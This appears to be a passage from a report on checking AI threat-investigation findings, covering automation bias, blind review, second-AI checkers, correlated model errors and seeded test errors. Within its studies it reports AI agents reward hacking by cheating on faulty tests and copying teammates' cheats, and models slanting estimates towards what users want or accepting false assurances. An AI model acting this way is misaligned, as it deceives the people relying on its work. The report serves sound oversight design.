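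There is less evidence from security work. In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave six security tasks to 11 master's students working unaided and 10 who could use any language model. The students with a model did better on most tasks. For example, 88% of them recognised one harmless email as legitimate, compared with only 18% of the unaided students. But on a hard question about choosing a defence, several students with a model picked the wrong strategy.

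The researchers did not deliberately include wrong advice, so these focus groups can't show how often the students would have followed it. But answers to several tasks varied less in the group that had a model, which supports the earlier concern about averaging estimates from reviewers who have all read the same AI summary.

### When people distrust AI advice

Van Gerwen and colleagues found what looks like the opposite tendency. They gave master's students eight threat reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and labelled the final recommendation in each as coming from either a human expert or an AI algorithm. The students tended to disagree more with the recommendations labelled as AI. Those with more security expertise agreed with the recommendations more often, while knowledge of machine learning made no difference.

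This finding is compatible with the others because Van Gerwen and colleagues changed the label on the advice, while the medical researchers changed whether the advice was right. A person can become less willing to accept AI advice in general without getting better at recognising which advice is wrong.

Suppose a reviewer receives 100 findings, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong:

| | Right findings approved (of 70) | Wrong findings approved (of 30) | Total approved |
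|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting reviewer | 63 | 18 | 81 |
| Distrustful reviewer | 56 | 15 | 71 |

The distrustful reviewer disagrees with the AI more often, just as the students did, but still approves half of the wrong findings. This reviewer also rejects 14 sound findings, twice as many as the trusting reviewer. Telling staff to be more sceptical could have the same result.

The effect of the label also depends on what people know about the adviser. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people followed a human analyst more than an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but followed the AI more when the adviser was described as still in training. The students in the Dutch experiment also had a whole report from which to form their own opinion, while someone judging a half-hidden aircraft in seven seconds has much less to weigh against the advice.

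### Sources, passages and explanations

The material shown beside an AI's answer can help or hinder reviewers in telling right findings from wrong ones. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, tested three kinds of material. They asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation by a language model.

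| Shown beside the answer | Seconds per correct judgment | Answers accepted | Judgments correct | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | about 81% | about 84% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | about 40% | about 98% |

The last two columns follow from the others. If w is the share of wrong answers that people accepted, and 30% of all answers were wrong:

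w = (share of answers accepted − share of judgments correct + 0.3) / 0.6

For the explanation group, w is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60%, so these participants caught only about 40% of the errors. Their overall accuracy was not significantly lower than the other groups', because most of the answers were right and they accepted nearly all of those. They were as confident in their judgments as the other groups.

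The example team's findings are wrong much more often. If only a third of flagged accounts break the rules, as estimated earlier, about 135 of the 200 accounts in the weekly short checks belong to innocent customers. If all 200 checks concerned bans and reviewers behaved like these participants, they would wrongly ban about 81 customers after reading AI explanations and 26 after reading passages. They would also clear one of the 65 real offenders after reading explanations and about 10 after reading passages. The true numbers would differ, partly because reviewers who kept finding errors would become more suspicious.

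The experiment was a somewhat unfair test of explanations. The researchers told the model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, while participants read that "a different AI" would check whether each answer was correct. A model told to look for faults might do less damage. But an AI investigator also usually argues in its summary for the verdict it has already reached. Professional reviewers might be more careful than the volunteers, who had no stake in the articles.

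Accuracy also depended on the type of claim. For simple facts, such as a study's location, it was about the same with all three kinds of material. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were more accurate than people with the explanation. Judging whether an account broke a rule or who runs an operation also requires combining several pieces of information, so reviewers should be most wary of explanations for those judgments.

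Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle AI errors. It found that sources and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, while explanations could increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. A source makes an answer easier to check, but an explanation may just make it feel complete. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy. Adding visual explanations did not remove the effect.

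Sources can also mislead. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a language model. When the AI's advice came with a citation that supported it, physicians adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Opening a source can protect a reader if it contradicts the answer, but a source that appears to support the answer gives the reader less reason to keep looking.

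In a threat investigation, the AI usually chooses which records to show. The software in the CSIRO experiment picked paragraphs that shared the most words with the answer. A similar search for account 2086 would find its 40 emails imitating a bank but might leave out the earlier conversation about a staff awareness exercise. The team should therefore have its software retrieve records supporting the best innocent explanation as well as the accusation.

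General on-screen warnings do little. Blanchard and colleagues report that the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students took diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular AI tends to fail was more promising and helped them catch errors in three kinds of task. The example team could add a note beside each dismissal that followed an empty search, warning reviewers that AI investigators have often mistaken missing records for evidence of innocence.

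Showing reviewers a rating for each AI answer may also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. Because they saw both cues together, the trial can't show which one helped.

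### What security analysts ask a model

Analysts who can use a model however they like rarely ask it for a verdict. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked GPT-4 during live investigations between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked in security operations centres (SOCs) for eSentire, which monitors other companies' networks for intruders. The centres are in Ireland and Canada, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025).

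About 31% of the questions were about computer commands, usually what a particular command does. Another 22% asked for help with wording, such as "make this better", and 11% were about code. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Three-quarters of the conversations with more than one question ended after two or three questions. One analyst asked roughly 600 questions, while 34 of the 45 analysts used the model only lightly.

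Singh and colleagues conclude that most analysts wanted evidence and context so that they could decide for themselves. They recommend that tools show evidence by default and leave out the verdict. Few of the analysts' requests were for verdicts, which supports this, but the model was also in a poor position to give one because it had no access to the internet or the company's systems, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data.

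An explanation can also largely reveal the model's verdict. GPT-4 often inferred what a command was meant to achieve and pointed out suspicious behaviour. An analyst who reads that a command tries to log in without a password has a good idea whether the model would label it malicious, even without asking. The study did not measure whether the answers were correct or whether the analysts made better or faster decisions.

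Newer tools give analysts less choice. CLUE, for example, labels an alert and adds a confidence score before any analyst sees it. Over-reliance was a central concern in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of 25 people who work in security operations. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers worked as analysts while they built and observed an AI assistant. The paper cites a test with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that test, summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained factual errors. When analysts worked on the summaries with the model, they saved effort and the summaries were more readable and consistent.

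### The Mayfield fingerprint

People can also come to agree on another person's wrong answer. On 11 March 2004, bombs on trains in Madrid killed 191 people. Spanish police found a bag of detonators in a van and lifted fingerprints from the bag. CounterPunch's *The FBI and the Myth of Fingerprints* (2006) recounts that the police sent digital images of the prints to the FBI on 17 March, and that the FBI's laboratory ran them through its automated fingerprint database.

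The search returned Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, as a possible match. An FBI examiner concluded that the print was Mayfield's, and other examiners who knew of that conclusion confirmed it. The FBI arrested him on 6 May and held him for two weeks. *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest* (Ryan, 2006) reports that he was released when Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

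The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the error in *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006). The two prints were similar, but examiners had overlooked "important differences" between them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006). JURIST's *DOJ faults FBI for Mayfield Madrid bombings misidentification* (2006) adds that the examiners resisted re-examining their work.

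The mistake also raised doubts about older cases. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the laboratory re-examined earlier identifications that had begun with a digital print and a database search. The laboratory also began reviewing the cases of prisoners awaiting execution who might have been convicted on an FBI fingerprint identification.

A database search makes this kind of error more likely because it returns the most similar prints, whether or not the right person is in the database. Suppose one person in a million has a print close enough to mislead an examiner. A search of 20 million people would turn up about 20 of them. An AI that searches 100,000 accounts for the one most like a known offender has the same problem. The resemblance is weaker evidence than it would be if the team had noticed the account for some other reason.

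The later examiners should have guarded against such a coincidence, but they knew the first verdict. Their agreement was therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, like several news reports that all repeat one source.

### Blind verification and staged review

In blind verification, a second examiner judges the evidence without knowing what the first one decided. Hiding the written verdict is not enough if a laboratory sends only its matches for verification, because the second examiner can then infer the verdict from receiving the case.

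The example team's review queue has the same weakness because it contains only flagged accounts. The team could, without extra work, mix the 50 or so dismissed accounts it can audit each week with the 200 flagged ones.

Staged review controls when a person learns each piece of information. A fingerprint examiner would first mark the features visible in the print from the crime scene, and only then see the suspect's print. Otherwise the examiner might start to see the suspect's features in a blurred patch of the original. For an attribution, the stages could be:

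1. The reviewer reads the records of what the accounts did, without the AI's summary or the name of any suspect, and writes down what they show.
2. The reviewer sees the profiles of several groups that might be responsible, including the AI's candidate but without any indication of which one it is, and gives each a probability.
3. The reviewer learns about tips from other companies and the reasons for the original flag, and updates the probabilities.
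4. The reviewer sees the AI's verdict and argument, and gives a final answer.

The software saves the reviewer's answer at each stage, so a later reader can see what changed the reviewer's mind. Suppose a reviewer gives a group a 40% probability after the second stage, 50% after the third and 85% after the fourth. If the AI's argument pointed to a record the reviewer had missed, the final jump may be justified. If it contained nothing new, the reviewer has probably counted the same evidence twice, because the AI based its verdict on records the reviewer had already considered. A second person should then look at the case.

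Staging the review will still let some information through. For example, messages in Russian suggest a Russian-speaking operator before anyone sees a group's name. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts belong in the first stage, and a poor choice could hide something the reviewer needs.

### Four arrangements and their costs

These ideas lead to four practical ways to arrange a check:

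| Arrangement | Steps | Extra cost for the example team |
|---|---|---|
| Judge first | Read the records, write a verdict, see the AI's answer, then keep or change the verdict and say why | About 1 minute on a short check and 5 on a referral |
| Evidence without a verdict | Read the records and write a verdict, which software compares with the AI's | More reading than with a summary, plus time to settle disagreements |
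| Argue the opposite | Read the finding, write the best case against it, look for a record that supports that case, then decide | About 2 minutes, which the short check already includes |
| Two blind reviewers | Two people judge the records separately, and a third settles any disagreement | Up to twice the reviewing time, plus the third person's |

The times are estimates. One more minute on each short check would reduce the weekly number from 200 to about 184.

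**Judging first** puts the reviewer's own opinion on record before the AI can influence it. The aircraft experiments used this order but had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Singh and colleagues cite research in which delaying the AI's answer reduced over-reliance but risked people relying on it too little. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than doctors with conventional resources. That result is about overall diagnostic performance, so it doesn't show which order protects more when the AI is wrong.

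In the same trial, doctors working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Even if the same were true of threat findings, a company could still have reason to pay for human reviewers. An average can hide the cases that matter most to an innocent customer, and a reviewer may be able to obtain evidence the AI never had, for example by phoning the bank.

**Showing evidence without a verdict** has the most direct experimental support, since people shown passages caught about twice as many errors as those shown an explanation. They also took about 30% longer and rejected more right answers. Handling disagreements would add even more time. Even a perfect reviewer would disagree with the AI about all of the roughly 135 innocent customers in the short checks, and spending six more minutes on each would take 13.5 hours a week. For single-account bans, the team could take no action when the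 reviewer disagrees and send only a sample of those cases to a second person.

**Arguing the opposite** takes little effort but has weaker evidence. Irons and colleagues mention research in which a model gave the case for and against a claim, which may reduce over-reliance but does not eliminate it. Presenting the two cases in columns of equal length may also make them look evenly matched when one is much weaker. In the short check, reviewers already look for a record that supports the opposite case, but they read the AI's verdict first, so arguing the opposite works better as an addition to one of the other arrangements.

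Two blind reviewers can catch many more errors than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 70% of wrong findings, and the team rejects a finding if either one objects. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so they catch 91%. If 20 of every 100 wrong findings contain a record that would mislead any reviewer, and their other mistakes are independent, they catch only about 79%. If the second reviewer always defers to the first, the figure stays at 70%. The rule also rejects more sound findings. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of them, the pair rejects 19%.

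The best evidence for separate judgments is the UK trial of intelligence analysts, in which averaging two or three people's estimates reduced the error considerably, though the trial did not involve AI advice. A full second review of all 40 referrals would take another 60 hours a week, which the team can't spare. A full second review of one public attribution would take eight hours, as long as 40 short checks, and might be worth it when the accusation is especially serious.

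The team could combine these arrangements with little extra time. For short checks, the software would hide the likelihood, confidence and proposed action on the AI's form until the reviewer had read the records and entered a verdict. For referrals and attributions, the main reviewer would work in stages. The other people who estimate probabilities would not see the AI's verdict or the main reviewer's, and would choose which available records to open.

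Once reviewers have given their own answer, they should see the AI's, because the AI may have found something they missed. If they change their minds, they should name the record that persuaded them. If a customer appeals or new evidence appears, the case should go to someone who hasn't judged it, since the original reviewer may be as reluctant to reopen it as the FBI's examiners were.

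## Using a second AI as a checker

The example team has no time for a second human review of most findings, but another language model could check all 1,470. At AIDA's cost of 11 cents per alert, this would cost about $160 a week, and the last finding would get as long a check as the first.

The more often this AI checker makes the same mistakes as the AI investigator, the less their agreement supports a finding. The team will still want to treat a finding as confirmed when the two agree.

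### What agreement is worth

Suppose each model gives a yes-or-no verdict and is wrong on 10% of findings. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of findings (0.1 × 0.1). If the checker repeats half of the investigator's errors, both are wrong on 5%:

| Of 100 findings | Independent errors | Checker repeats half |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 81 | 85 |
| Models disagree | 18 | 10 |
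| Both models wrong | 1 | 5 |
| Share of agreed findings that are wrong | 1.2% | 5.6% |

With 1,470 findings a week, about 74 errors would get past both models if the team used the checker that repeats errors, compared with 15 for the other checker. The one that repeats errors may still seem better, because it disagrees less often and so makes less work for the team.

The example team's flagged accounts contain many more errors than that. In the earlier calculation, the second check used different evidence, and 81% of the findings that survived it were right. If it had repeated half of the investigator's false accusations, 498 innocent customers would have remained flagged instead of 100, and only 46% of the surviving findings would have been right.

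Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If p and q are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors (0 if they are independent):

share on which both are wrong = p × q + ρ × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

With both error rates at 10%, the chance that both models are wrong is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so the right-hand column of the table corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. Whatever the correlation, the two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong.

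### How often models share mistakes

Correlations close to that level are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

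The nine models combined were right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right in 90.9% of cases. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. With errors this correlated, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences.

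Even with better models, a second AI may miss the first one's errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed. Errors overlapped more among more accurate models, even those from different companies. Models used as judges also overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one.

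Using a checker from a different model family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge simple true-or-false claims, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity in two ways. With one method, errors correlated at 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

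The formula shows why the gain is small. If both models have a 10% error rate, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 cuts the share of cases both get wrong from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving the checker's error rate instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, cuts it to 2.9%. A team should therefore not accept a much less accurate checker just because another company made it. The share of false claims accepted by both models also ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs in the study, so the team needs to test the pair it plans to use.

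AI reviewers show a similar lack of variety when they criticize scientific papers, a task closer to an investigation. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some by human reviewers and some by three AI models. The researchers also paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper in 21.0% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers.

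The scientists judged more than 80% of the AI criticisms correct, so this overlap does not measure shared errors. The researchers also limited each AI review, but not the human ones, to five points, and short lists of the main problems may overlap more. For a checker, the AI reviewers' omissions matter more than the overlap. Together, the three models commented on 83.0% of the places that human reviewers had criticised but made only 46.3% of the same criticisms. A panel of AI checkers could likewise open the right login record but miss what is odd about it.

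### Hints about the wanted answer

A checker can also go wrong because of how someone words the request. In *Intelligence Without Integrity*, Allen and Peterson (2026) gave fourteen models invented data on hospital prices before and after a merger. The researchers had built a price rise into the data, so they knew the right answer. One prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices", another said "I want to show that" they do, and a third asked the model to show that they do not. The researchers collected 2,160 responses, some of them on a copy of the data relabelled as retail sales.

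The most accurate models under the neutral wording were often the ones that shifted most under pressure. Given the same data and question, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all reported a much smaller price rise when the user wanted to show there was none.

Allen and Peterson argue that a model asked to "show" something may present the result sympathetically but should not change the estimate itself, even though the request could be read as an instruction to make a one-sided case. That is the right standard for a checker, because its verdict is useful only if it doesn't depend on what the team hopes to hear. The study tested fourteen models on invented prices, so we can't tell from it how large the effect would be in threat investigations, but it is a good reason not to choose a checker on benchmark accuracy alone.

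An investigator who writes "Confirm that account 2086 was phishing" weakens the check by suggesting the answer to the second model. "Determine what account 2086 used these emails for" reveals less about the expected answer. Hints can also come from a queue named "confirmed scams", or from the first model's summary if it ends by recommending a ban.

Telling the checker to refute the finding is also a hint. A model told to do this may produce objections even to a sound finding, so the team should treat its output as an argument to examine and get the verdict from a neutral question. For serious findings, Allen and Peterson's advice suggests asking three times, once neutrally, once for confirmation and once for refutation. If the verdict changes with the wording, a person should look at the case.

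### Assurances from tools and other agents

Models are also selective about which claims they check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had eleven model configurations look for security flaws in code accompanied by notes from an automated analysis tool. The study covered 16,572 audits. Some notes were true, while others incorrectly described a missing safety check as present or an existing one as missing. The model could have disproved each false note by reading the code.

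False assurances lowered the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the model looked for the safety check and found it. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually find the error but hadn't looked for it.

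In a threat investigation, the statement "planned maintenance explains this login" implies that someone has already checked, and a second AI that accepts it without verifying it will approve the dismissal even if it is wrong. "No sign of a stolen key" may be just as risky. It supports an accusation rather than a dismissal, but it also implies that someone has already checked.

Liu and Gao found that rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code but by only 7 points on new code, a gain that could have been chance. It worked better to check each claim in a separate call and then show the model which ones the code contradicted. In a test planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model improved from 78% to 84%, but that gain was not statistically significant. Deleting the refuted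 claims helped less than marking them as contradicted.

Agents can also copy bad behavior from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. When a shared record contained only honest work, 4% of the agents cheated, compared with 94% when it contained a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

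Adding an AI reviewer did not stop agents from cheating. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated, even though nearly all of those cheats were labeled "rejected". In another experiment, with single agents, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this.

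A similar shortcut in threat investigation would be to mark a required search as done without running it. Vaid tested only programming, and one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied the cheat and always reported the faulty test. Still, the example team would be wise not to let its AI investigators browse one another's approved findings, and not to tell them that a completed form is enough for approval.

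Starting each case afresh also helps. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first one's written notes, the rate fell to 39%.

Giving one model all the evidence works better than having several models discuss a case when each has only part of it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents choosing between two options. The facts they all shared favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents pointed to the right one. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5, the best model tested, reached about 85%, so newer models may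 be less prone to this problem. A checker that can read every record avoids it.

### Designing the checker

The example team could run the check in five steps:

1. Start a new session. The checker receives the account's identifier, the relevant rule and access to the raw records. It does not see the investigator's summary, verdict or notes, or any earlier findings.
2. Ask a neutral question. The checker runs its own searches and gives a verdict, with "cannot tell" as a permitted answer.
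3. Test the investigator's claims. A separate call takes each claim on the form, including every assurance, and marks it as supported, contradicted or unresolved, with the record that decides it.
4. Name the missing evidence. The checker must identify the record most likely to change the verdict and state whether anyone has retrieved it.
5. Compare the results. Ordinary software sets the two verdicts side by side and sends disagreements, contradicted claims and important gaps to a person.

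For account 2086, a checker given only the sentence "no evidence of permission" would probably agree with it. Given the raw records, the checker might find the conversation that the investigator missed. If it doesn't, the fourth step might still lead it to ask whether the bank commissioned a test.

The checker runs in a new session partly because of Vaid's findings and partly because Tsegai and colleagues showed that models reviewing their own decisions in the same context overturned more correct verdicts than they fixed wrong ones. They also showed that a system with a separate challenger and judge missed far fewer attacks. Having the checker fill in an ACH matrix is optional at best, since structured techniques improved some models' answers and made others' worse.

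Requiring the checker to name missing evidence will produce some false reports. The scientists who rated AI reviewers left 37 comments about a model reporting something as missing when it was in the paper. Software should search the investigation log for the supposedly missing record before a person spends time on the report.

Where possible, the checker should be a different model from the investigator, provided it is about as accurate. The team can also use a test from Gorbett and colleagues that requires no known answers. The team asks each model, in separate sessions, whether "the account broke the phishing rule" is true and whether "the account did not break the phishing rule" is true. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. Passing proves little, because a model can be consistently wrong.

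Sending every disagreement to a person may be more than the team can manage. If the checker clears 90% of the 995 innocent customers and wrongly clears 10% of the 475 offenders, it will disagree with the investigator about 943 findings a week. Reviewing those at 12 minutes each would take 189 hours, and the team has only 40 hours for short checks. For ordinary single-account bans, the team can leave the account open by default when the models disagree, and have people review only the cases with the most serious suspected harm and a random sample of the rest. This protects most of the innocent customers, but any of the roughly 47 wrongly cleared offenders whose cases nobody reviews would keep their accounts.

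### Decisions that still need a person

AI sometimes judges better than people do. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, important and well supported, compared with 48.2% of those from the best human reviewer of each paper. A better reason to keep a human reviewer is that people tend to notice different things than AI does. When Kim, Yoon and colleagues paired criticisms from one human and one AI reviewer, only 5.1% of the pairs made the same point, not much more than when both reviewers were human. That benefit depends on the person judging first, so the software should also hide any label such as "confirmed by two AIs" until the reviewer has entered a verdict.

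Public attributions, referrals and bans on whole networks should always go to a person, even if both models agree, because mistakes in them are hard to undo. With attributions, both models may also have learned from the same published reports. If a security company named the wrong group years ago, both models can repeat the name without either copying the other.

A person should also decide cases that depend on what is normal in a particular community. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 of 260 critical comments, was that they lacked knowledge of a field's customs. One model criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing data that laboratories like CERN usually keep internal. A checker could similarly misjudge a penetration tester's commands or a residents' group that shares a template for its letters. The person deciding the case needs to know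 that community or ask someone who does, because otherwise they may make the same mistake.

Some evidence, such as the bank's answer about account 2086, isn't in the records. A person can judge whether the employee who gives that answer has the authority to confirm a test. Someone also has to decide how much risk to innocent customers the company will accept to stop one more scammer, and answer for that choice when a customer appeals. More accurate models could inform that decision, but their agreement doesn't determine how the company should weigh the two harms.

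## Measuring whether the review catches errors

Hidden verdicts, blind reviewers and neutral questions should help people catch wrong findings, but a team can't tell from its ordinary records whether they do. An approval looks the same in the log whether the reviewer read the evidence or just clicked approve. To measure the review, the team needs cases where it learns the right answer independently of the reviewer.

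### Why agreement with the AI is a poor measure

Google evaluates its triage agent partly by "verdict alignment", according to *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation* (Willner, 2025). The agent labels an alert a true or false positive, a human analyst investigates the same alert, and Google compares the two verdicts. The analysts are either experts from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, or users of the product. Google also tests the agent on "golden datasets", collections of cases with trusted answers.

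Comparing verdicts is a reasonable way to test the agent if the analyst hasn't seen its answer, but Willner doesn't specify whether analysts see it first. If they do, alignment may be high because they follow the agent's answer.

How often a reviewer agrees with the AI does not show how well the reviewer catches errors. Suppose 30 of 100 findings are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything agrees with the AI 100% of the time, while one who makes no mistakes agrees 70% of the time, so ranking staff by agreement would put the first reviewer on top. Approval rates have the same fault. A reviewer who rejects 30 findings at random has the same 70% approval rate as the perfect one, but catches only about nine of the errors and rejects about 21 sound findings.

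Agreement rates also hide missed attacks when attacks are rare. If 5 of 1,000 alerts are attacks and the agent dismisses all 1,000, an expert who spots every attack still agrees with the agent 99.5% of the time.

### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a finding that the team knows to be wrong and places in the review queue to see whether reviewers catch it. The best seeded errors are real mistakes from closed cases, with names and identifiers changed. The team can also add an error to a correct finding, for example by listing an unrelated local newspaper as part of a network of fake news sites. The finding's form must still be complete and its links must work, or reviewers will recognise the test by its appearance.

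Reviewers should know that the queue contains test findings, but not which ones they are. Software has to stop an approved test from triggering a ban, a referral or an entry on a shared list. The team should also add some findings it knows to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every seeded error.

Suppose the example team adds five seeded errors a week to its short checks, and reviewers catch 24 of the first 40. That is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% interval (the range of true catch rates that fit the result reasonably well) is about 45% to 74%. If reviewers catch 30 of the next 40 after the team redesigns the review screen, the rise to 75% could easily be luck. With 400 seeded errors, the interval around 60% would narrow to about 55% to 65%, but at five a week that would take a year and a half.

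The result also covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. The team should therefore count catches separately for misread records, misapplied rules, mistaken links and wrong identities, even though the numbers in each group will be small.

### What airports learned from projecting false threats

Airports have used seeded errors for decades. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags, and records whether the screener reacts. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years.

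The airport had also run covert tests, sending people through security with real prohibited items, so the researchers could compare the two kinds of test. Screeners with better projection scores were more likely to find the real items. A score one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between screeners, went with nearly half again the odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the projected threats than of the smuggled ones, and Buser and colleagues warn against assuming that a screener who scores 90% will detect 90% of real threats. Seeded errors could similarly overstate how well a review team performs if they are easier to spot than the AI's own mistakes.

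It also took many projections to tell good screeners from weak ones. Reliability, in this context, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from luck. It reached 0.7 after roughly 100 projections per screener. For decisions with consequences for an individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. A standard formula, the Spearman–Brown prediction, matched the data well:

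new reliability = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of the existing test and k is the new test's length divided by the existing test's. If 100 cases give a reliability of 0.7, then ten cases (k = 0.1) give 0.19. If four reviewers share five seeded errors a week, each would need 80 weeks to see 100. The example team can therefore use seeded errors to judge its review process, but it has little basis for ranking its reviewers unless they differ far more than the screeners did.

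The airport's test became less informative over time. The average score rose past 90%, and because most screeners were now scoring close to the maximum, the number of projections needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The screeners may have become more skilled or just more familiar with the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the images that nearly everyone detects, and a review team should retire its easiest seeded errors for the same reason.

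### Why people miss rare errors

Seeding also exposes reviewers to errors more often, which may itself help them catch errors. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for a target in a series of images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that they missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

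*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their ability to tell a target from a distraction did not change significantly. Radiologists and airport screeners did not differ significantly from novices, so experience may offer little protection. Smaller studies reported larger effects, which suggests the average may be exaggerated.

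All of these were visual searches, which differ from reading an account's logs. Phishing experiments are somewhat closer. In *So Many Phish, So Little Time* (Sarno and Neider, 2021), people sorted emails as legitimate or not, and they could become worse at telling the two apart when phishing was rare. Across the three experiments, participants did little better than chance and were overconfident.

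In the example team's queue of flagged accounts, about two-thirds of the findings are wrong, so errors there are common. The effect should be much stronger among dismissed accounts, where about one in 3,900 belongs to an offender. It could also appear in the flagged queue as the AI improves. If only 2% of findings were wrong, reviewers might catch a smaller share of the errors than they do now.

Known remedies for missing rare targets are limited. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved detection, but they also produced more false alarms. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and concluded, in *Low prevalence targets are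 primarily missed due to mind wandering*, that wandering attention is the main cause of these misses. If so, shorter review sessions might help.

Feedback after every image made people even more reluctant to report rare targets in Caruso and colleagues' analysis, probably because nearly all of it confirmed that nothing was there. Summaries after a block of images had no detectable effect, though all the evidence on them came from one publication. A weekly summary of seeded errors, including the missed ones, is therefore probably better than a message after each case. In one mammography experiment, feedback that exaggerated people's misses made them report too many targets rather than too few. A team that tried this would be deceiving its reviewers and might lead them to make more false accusations.

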